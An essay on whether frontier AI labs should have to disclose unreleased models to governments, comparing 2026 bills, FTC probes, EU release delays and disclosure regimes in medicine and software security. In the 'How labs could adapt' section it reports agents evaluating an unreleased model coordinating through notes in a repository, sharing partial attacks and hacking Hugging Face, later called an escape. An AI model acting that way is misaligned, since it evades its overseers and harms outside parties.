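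Documents like this can reveal problems that testing a finished model would miss. According to 吕, the report disclosed that for almost a year a setting meant for internal use had switched off Anthropic's filter against dangerous biological information for about 50,000 outside contractors. The setting had also switched off the logs, so normal monitoring didn't catch the problem. Anthropic's review of the incident, which involved about 133 million exchanges, found no evidence of misuse.

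Labs' own policies would not reliably ensure that governments learn about unreleased models. The Future of Life Institute asked companies whether they had a written rule to notify the authorities about a model too dangerous to deploy, even if they never released it. One company, apparently OpenAI, said it had none, and another said it would notify a regulator. Google said it would "aim to share relevant information" with governments where that would help safety. On 9 October President Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. Officials could learn about an unreleased model from such a report, but only after something had gone wrong.

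## How would a duty to share before release change what labs disclose?

A duty to share would change what labs choose to test, record and release, as well as what governments know. No country has had a general duty of this kind long enough to measure its effects. The available evidence comes from the voluntary reviews of 2026, labs' reactions to other rules, and disclosure laws in medicine and software security.

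### How labs could adapt

If a planned release triggers the duty, labs can comply most easily by handing over a nearly finished model. Officials in the federal review reportedly prefer this too, since they can then test what customers will get. But testing that model may not show them what happened earlier in its development. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, relays an account by OpenAI's researchers of how the Hugging Face hack began. In early May, agents evaluating an unreleased model got stuck on security tasks and started leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The notes grew into a kind of message board where the agents shared partial attacks and divided up the work. OpenAI disclosed the hack in July. A government that received only the final model could have tested it thoroughly without learning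 any of this.

A duty tied to release also gives labs a reason to keep a model internal for longer, or permanently. This effect is probably small for a flagship product, because the lab can prepare the launch during a 30-day review and would lose a lot of money by never selling the model. The effect could be larger for a model that is barely worth selling, such as an expensive one whose distilled copies bring in most of the revenue. The lab could submit and sell only the copies, and never show officials the original.

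The events of 2026 don't show that the review has led labs to keep models in-house. Anthropic's staff used "Model 2" heavily while the company had no plans to release it, but labs had reasons to keep models in-house before the review existed. The review didn't visibly slow releases either. After officials finished the framework in August, OpenAI and Anthropic launched several models in September, and Anthropic launched another in November.

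A lab could also describe real use as research or testing. Most rules need an exemption for testing, or a lab would have to publish a report every time it invited an outside evaluator. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from July, doesn't count a model as deployed if the lab gives it to outsiders mainly to develop or evaluate it. A lab might use that wording to present a limited preview as an evaluation, especially if its partners had agreed to report faults.

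Charnock and colleagues avoid much of this problem by counting AI research itself as internal deployment, so a lab that says it is using a model "only for research" has admitted that the rule applies. The boundaries are still unclear. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) asks whether a ban on AI that improves itself would cover a coding agent that improves a training pipeline, or one that runs experiments and picks the best results. Lorica is sceptical of new regulation in general, but the question is a good one. This uncertainty is less of a problem for disclosure than for a ban, because a lab that isn't sure whether something counts can report it with little burden.

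### Testing less and writing less

A duty to share before release would give officials only what a lab has investigated and written down. Charnock and colleagues warn that pressure to publish information about internal governance could discourage labs from examining their own practices too closely.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, gave labs a practical reason in 2026 to consider how a duty to share would affect what they disclose. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation, begun that summer, into possible consumer protection violations. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other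 AI companies had received similar demands, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

The FTC was using powers it already had, so labs face this risk with or without a new duty to share. Any frank internal memo about an unreleased model may end up with an agency or in a lawsuit. Destroying the memo to keep it from investigators would be a crime, but not writing it is usually legal. No public evidence shows that the probe has made any lab test less or keep fewer records, though such a change would be very hard to see from outside.

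An example with invented figures shows how a badly designed duty could discourage testing. Suppose a test has a 10% chance of finding a serious problem, and that finding the problem early saves the lab $150 million. Ignoring the price of the test itself, testing is worth $15 million to the lab on average. Now suppose that the lab must publish what it finds, and that the resulting delays, lawsuits and bad publicity cost $200 million. Testing is then worth

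0.1 × ($150 million − $200 million) = −$5 million

so a lab that cares only about money won't test. If the lab could report in confidence and the report cost it only $80 million, testing would be worth $7 million.

A law can also require every lab to run certain tests before a certain date. A lab would then gain nothing by avoiding the tests, though it could still do them badly. President Biden's reporting rule and California's SB 53 instead require little testing but place a burden on labs that do it.

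Scrutiny can also improve behaviour. Charnock and colleagues cite research finding that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit. The two effects are compatible. Having to report only what they happen to find gives people a reason not to look, but knowing that an auditor will check whether they did the work encourages them to do it.

### Saying less in public

Labs publish system cards and risk reports partly to reassure governments. If they could do that privately, they would have one less reason to publish, and they could tell critics that the authorities already had the details. The July FRONTIER Act would let labs report privately when they deploy a model under confidentiality obligations for security or national security reasons. A lab could send its report to the Commerce Department and postpone publication until it deployed the model without those obligations. A preview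 like Project Glasswing could then, in principle, take place without the public knowing that the model existed.

So far labs don't seem to be publishing less. In the six weeks after officials finished the federal framework, OpenAI published several documents about Astra, and Anthropic published a 186-page risk report that covered an unreleased model. But both were under heavy public pressure after the summer's hacks, and they might publish less without it.

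Confidential reports could even make publication easier. Charnock and colleagues point out that a lab can publish a redacted version of the quarterly report it has already written for a regulator. They expect the main burden to come at the start, when a lab has to inventory its internal models and set up a reporting process.

### Delayed releases in the EU and UK

The best data on how labs respond to regulation come from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a technical report from GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. For each release, the researchers compared availability in the EU and UK with availability in the United States, then used public sources to judge the most likely reason for any difference.

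Labs delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta did so most often, with about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in the UK. Most of these delays and withheld releases did not keep Europeans from using the best model available. The UK never waited for the model that ranked highest on Epoch AI's capabilities index. The EU waited once, for 71 days, for the web version of Claude 3 Opus, though European developers could already use that model through the API.

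The researchers tentatively name regulation as the main cause of 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases. This was mostly data protection law, especially the rules on training models with personal data. Another nine cases seem to have had a different main cause, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. The researchers found no strong evidence that the EU AI Act had delayed anything, but the Act's rules for general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months of the period and were not yet enforceable.

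These findings show that labs will skip a market when the rules there are costly or unclear, but they are much weaker evidence of how labs would respond to a duty to share. Data protection law can force a company to change a product or how it trains a model, which costs far more than sending a confidential report. The judgements about why labs skipped a market also rely on public statements by companies and journalists, and a company may prefer to blame a regulator for a product that wasn't ready.

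The method also can't detect the responses that matter most here. It compares Europe with the United States, so it misses any delay that affects every country equally, and its data don't include models that labs never release anywhere. A lab can avoid European rules by launching elsewhere first, but avoiding a rule about internal use in California by going elsewhere would require moving its staff.

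Delays also became less common. The researchers found no publicly released model that a lab had delayed or withheld in the EU or UK in the first five months of 2026. They suggest this is because companies had built up their legal departments and regulators had clarified how the law applied. If so, uncertainty caused some of the delay that followed new rules, and a duty to share would cause less delay if lawmakers specified exactly what to send.

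### Why a shared duty could make labs more candid

When only one lab discloses a problem, it looks worse than its competitors, even if they have the same problem. When Anthropic reported in August 2026 that it had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models, readers could not tell whether its models were riskier than other companies' or whether it was just more open about the risk. If every large lab had to answer the same questions, a lab would no longer stand out just for disclosing a problem.

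There is some evidence that labs disclose more readily when their rivals are asked to do the same. Charnock and colleagues report that in 2026 METR examined the strongest internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, in the first assessment of internal-use risk to cover more than one lab. The labs took part voluntarily and may have had other motives, but each knew that METR was asking its rivals similar questions.

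A common rule could also stop labs from excusing their own weak practices by pointing to a competitor whose practices are weaker. Charnock and colleagues worry about such "marginal risk arguments". Disclosure makes these comparisons easier, so by itself it could lower standards as well as raise them. A minimum standard would limit how far they could fall. But the same researchers concede that labs might treat any list of disclosures as the most they need to do.

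A better-informed government might also correct public mistakes about the pace of progress. After GPT-5 disappointed people in August 2025, commentators and at least one White House official drew conclusions about AI in general from released models. Officials who received regular figures on internal models would not have to guess, and they could publish an industry average that did not identify any lab. If the share of computing power labs devoted to autonomous AI research doubled in a year, the public could see that work inside the labs was speeding up, even if the released products were unimpressive.

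This benefit depends on officials being willing to publish, and in June 2026 they told CAISI to pause its public reports. A government defending a policy may also publish only the figures that support it.

### Clinical trials

Since 2007, US law has required the sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results on the public website ClinicalTrials.gov, normally within a year of finishing the main measurements. Drug companies, like AI labs, may have results that would embarrass them or help a competitor.

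Compliance was poor at first. *Compliance with Results Reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov* (Anderson et al., 2015) examined 13,327 trials that had ended between 2008 and 2012 and probably fell under the law. Sponsors had posted results within 12 months of the trial's end for 13.4% of them, and by September 2013 for 38.3%. More detailed and clearer regulations took effect in 2017. *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) checked 4,209 trials due under those regulations. Sponsors had reported results on time for 40.9% of them and at some point for 63.8%. The law allowed fines of more than $10,000 a day, but the government had not yet imposed any.

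A legal duty alone therefore didn't make most sponsors report on time, even a decade after it became law. Companies did better than universities and other non-commercial sponsors, and organisations that ran many trials did better than those that ran few. This suggests inexperience or lack of staff was part of the problem. Frontier labs are rich, few in number and used to writing long reports, so they would probably file their forms more reliably than the average trial sponsor.

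Outsiders would find it harder to detect missing disclosures from AI labs than missing clinical trial results. Sponsors have to register a trial near its start and state what they will measure, which is how DeVito and colleagues could count the missing results. AI labs don't have to register internal models, so nobody could calculate the equivalent percentage for them. Trial results are also public, and campaigners can name the sponsors that are late. If a lab left a model out of a confidential summary, only a few officials could notice. The experience with clinical trials therefore supports a register of internal models more than another duty to send summaries.

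### China's rule on software flaws

Since September 2021, China has required a company that learns of a security flaw in its network product to report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days, usually before it has a fix. The rules also restrict telling foreign organisations other than the product's maker about flaws that aren't yet public.

*Sleight of Hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), an Atlantic Council study, found that the ministry's system passes information from these reports to other bodies, including the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, which also hacks foreign targets. Microsoft wrote in its 2022 *Digital Defense Report* that the new rule likely explained an increase in attacks from China using previously unknown flaws. That is an informed guess, since outsiders rarely know where an attacker learned of a flaw.

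A duty to share can change whom people tell, as a case from China shows. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud company found a severe flaw in Log4j, a logging tool used in software worldwide, and told the volunteers who maintain it, as security researchers are supposed to do. China's industry ministry then suspended a partnership with the company for six months because it had not promptly told the ministry, according to Chinese press reports at the time.

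American agencies could also be tempted to use what labs send them. The June 2026 executive order gives a leading role in testing to the NSA, which both protects government systems and spies on other countries. A model that finds unknown flaws would help with both jobs. The White House also briefly tried to have US agencies test new models before British testers did, which resembles China's preference for being told first.

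A report of an unrepaired flaw contains most of what an attack requires, whereas a summary of a model's risks doesn't enable one. The danger arises mainly when an agency gets access to the model itself, so the Chinese rule is a warning more about what a government might do with models that labs have to hand over than about written reports. US companies can also challenge the government in court and complain in public, as Anthropic has done, while a Chinese company is far less able to resist.

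### What the proposals would reveal

Several proposals from 2026 would tell the US government more about unreleased models than current law does. Charnock and colleagues offer a list of 15 questions, covering what internal models can do, how staff use them, what safeguards they have and how the company governs their use. They would start with four that they consider useful and fairly cheap to answer:

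- which worrying behaviours the lab watches for, and what it plans to do if it sees them
- how the abilities of internal models differ from those of public ones
- what safeguards the internal models have
- what share of the changes to the lab's training systems a human expert reviews, and how

Answers to the second question would come closest to revealing the gap between the lab's internal and public models, and answers to the fourth would show how much of its research the lab has handed over to AI.

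Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington nonprofit, focuses on that last subject. Its August blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), borrows from the quarterly reports that listed companies file with the US securities regulator. Labs would report figures that an auditor can check, such as the share of computing power used for autonomous research and the share of AI output that a person reviews. They would have four business days to report a material change. In October, ARI proposed a framework that would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models, according to *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

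The FRONTIER Act started as a bipartisan bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. The July text copies much of SB 53, including the quarterly summary of internal-use risks, but fixes some of its weaknesses. A lab would have to report the theft of weights or the loss of control of a model within 72 hours even if nobody was hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had to report its agents' escape. A lab would also need the Commerce Department's agreement to submit the risk summary less often.

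Two newer proposals go further. The draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal and external use. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require labs to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares these proposals with a revised FRONTIER Act that Trahan has since put forward without Obernolte's formal support.

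The table shows what each would reveal about a model that staff use for five months and the lab never releases.

| Proposal | When the lab must act | What officials would learn | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charnock and colleagues' list | After a significant change in internal use, or every 90 days | How internal models differ from public ones, their tasks and their safeguards | Regulators and outside evaluators, if they get access |
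| ARI's August blueprint | Every quarter, or within four business days of a material change | How much research AI does and how closely people supervise it, plus the results of government tests | Government examiners |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Every three months, unless officials agree to another schedule | A summary of risks from internal use | A yearly auditor and, for the largest labs, a licensed verifier |
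| SAFE AI Act, draft | Before internal use begins | The results of the government's own tests | Government evaluators inside the company |
| MONITOR Act | Before release | Nothing from the approval requirement, since the lab never seeks approval | Independent verification organisations |

Labs would disclose the most, and do so earliest, under the SAFE AI Act. But most of the act would not take effect until 18 months after it became law, which is longer than the time between Mythos Preview's first internal use and the launch of Fable 5.2.

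The labs' own proposals would give the government less power. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) says that OpenAI's June blueprint would require a CAISI evaluation before release but would not let the result block the release. A lab would then have less reason to hide things from the evaluators, but also less reason to fix what they find.

Anthropic circulated a confidential draft bill in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October. Under the draft, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophe was imminent. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress and objected that it would override some state laws. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not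 precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

### When should the duty begin?

A duty that begins at release comes too late to cover internal use. A duty that begins when a model reaches a dangerous capability seems better targeted. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes a June bill that would make developers report their models' dangerous capabilities. But labs discover capabilities by testing for them, so the lab that tests least would have the least to report. To avoid this, a law could presume that every new frontier model has the dangerous capability until the lab's tests show otherwise, which would give labs a reason to test early. OpenAI applied similar reasoning to Astra when it took precautions once it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level.

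Internal use is the hardest trigger for labs to avoid, but lawmakers would have to define when it begins. They could choose the point when staff outside the training team start using the model for real work. Because internal models keep changing, the lab would also need to report again later. Charnock and colleagues would require a report after any significant change and at least every 90 days. The 90-day deadline would apply even if a lab never admitted to a significant change. They acknowledge that companies might rush such frequent reports. One proposal they discuss would let a lab with little to report mostly reaffirm its earlier argument that the model is safe, but would require a full report after a big jump in capability.

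### Who checks the reports?

Charnock and colleagues accept that a lab could understate its risks if nobody outside can examine its models. They think labs have only weak incentives to mislead, because a written record would expose them later. This argument is plausible for outright lies but less convincing for a lab that chooses easy tests, since its record would look honest.

ARI wants checks on whether a lab follows its own safety framework and whether that framework is good enough. In its earlier critique of SB 53, ARI explained why the second check is necessary: the California law doesn't prevent a company from publishing a framework that commits it to almost nothing. Under the blueprint, government examiners would do all the checking at first. Private verifiers could take over some of it later, and labs would pay them through a fund run by the regulator.

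The July FRONTIER Act relies on private verifiers from the start for labs with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A verifier would have access to unredacted records, cover internal use, and report at least every six months. It would send each report to the lab and the government at the same time, so the lab could not edit it first. The verifier would also have to describe any limits the lab placed on its access. These are much better terms than outside testers usually get now.

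However, the bill's ban on knowingly false statements covers the public report at release but not the confidential quarterly summary. Lying to the government is already a crime under general federal law, but the bill's own fines would be easier to impose.

In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and others wrote that companies had not been fully transparent about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models. They asked for mandatory, independent audits. Hashim and colleagues report that the administration's AI task force has since told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. How much those auditors reveal will depend on whether they can see internal models and who receives their findings.

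Employees are another check on labs, which is important if labs write less down. A programmer may be the only person who can tell an official that a model described as "in testing" has been writing production code for months. SB 53 would not protect many such people. ARI's blueprint would protect whistleblowers who disclose violations, and their reports could prompt a special examination. The July FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public, presumably including employees and contractors, report a safety incident in confidence.

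### What could officials do with the information?

Confidentiality protects a lab from its rivals but not from the government that receives its report. The administration's task force has one committee on reporting and response and another, headed by FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, on enforcement and accountability, according to *美国人工智能事务主管：负责任开发AI的建议将很快发布* (杨, 2026). A lab that reports an incident to the task force is therefore reporting to a body that includes the head of an agency already investigating the industry. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that a Senate measure would also have the FTC enforce disclosure duties.

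ARI proposes that no developer should face a penalty "for a truthful disclosure alone". Labs that corrected their own mistakes in good faith would also be protected, but those that lied or failed to keep the required records would not. Disclosing misconduct would not excuse it. Penalties for disclosure and penalties for the underlying conduct will sometimes be hard to keep separate, because an agency that learns of a violation from a report can usually find other evidence of it.

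Labs also need to know when a report could lead officials to shut down a model. The proposals differ on how quickly the government could act and how soon a court would get involved:

- Under the July FRONTIER Act, a provisional order could last 45 days and a final one 90 days. The lab could ask for a fast hearing at which the government would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) adds that no other federal power could be used to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.
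- Under ARI's blueprint, an order would take effect at once but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.
- Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to convince a court first.

Anthropic's version would make labs least afraid to report, but it might be too slow if a model were already causing harm inside a lab. ARI's version would let officials act immediately and would involve a judge within days. All three versions would give labs more certainty than the export controls of June 2026, which had no published criteria.

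Trade secrets are easier to protect. ARI would exempt the reports from public records requests and require public summaries only on safety, evaluation and oversight, which are less commercially sensitive than a lab's research methods. The July FRONTIER Act would let labs redact what they publish if they sent the government a full copy, whereas SB 53 lets them keep the full copy themselves. Limiting what the public sees doesn't help if someone hacks the regulator, so officials should not collect weights or technical details they don't need.

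### Do secret rules favour large labs?

Most small labs have not seen the federal framework for reviewing models, though large labs have. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House in September to publish it. ARI and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the coalition, which argued that secrecy entrenches the biggest labs, according to Stan.

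A lab that knows the rules can plan its tests and launch dates around them, while a newcomer has to guess. Nolan also found that smaller labs and open-source developers worried customers would prefer closed models that looked "government-approved". The framework excludes open models, so their makers avoid the review but can't get that apparent approval.

Large labs also bear a burden, since the launches that the government has delayed were theirs. Lawmakers can spare small companies by limiting a duty to share to the few companies that train frontier models. ARI would cover labs that have started training a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Unlike SB 53 and the July FRONTIER Act, it has no revenue test, so it could also cover a well-funded lab that sells nothing and uses all its models internally.

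The objection is strongest against secret criteria and doesn't apply to confidential reports. Labs have good reasons to keep their answers from competitors, but those reasons don't justify keeping the government's questions secret. If officials published the questions, thresholds and deadlines, a new lab could prepare for the duty before it applied, and every lab could still answer in private.
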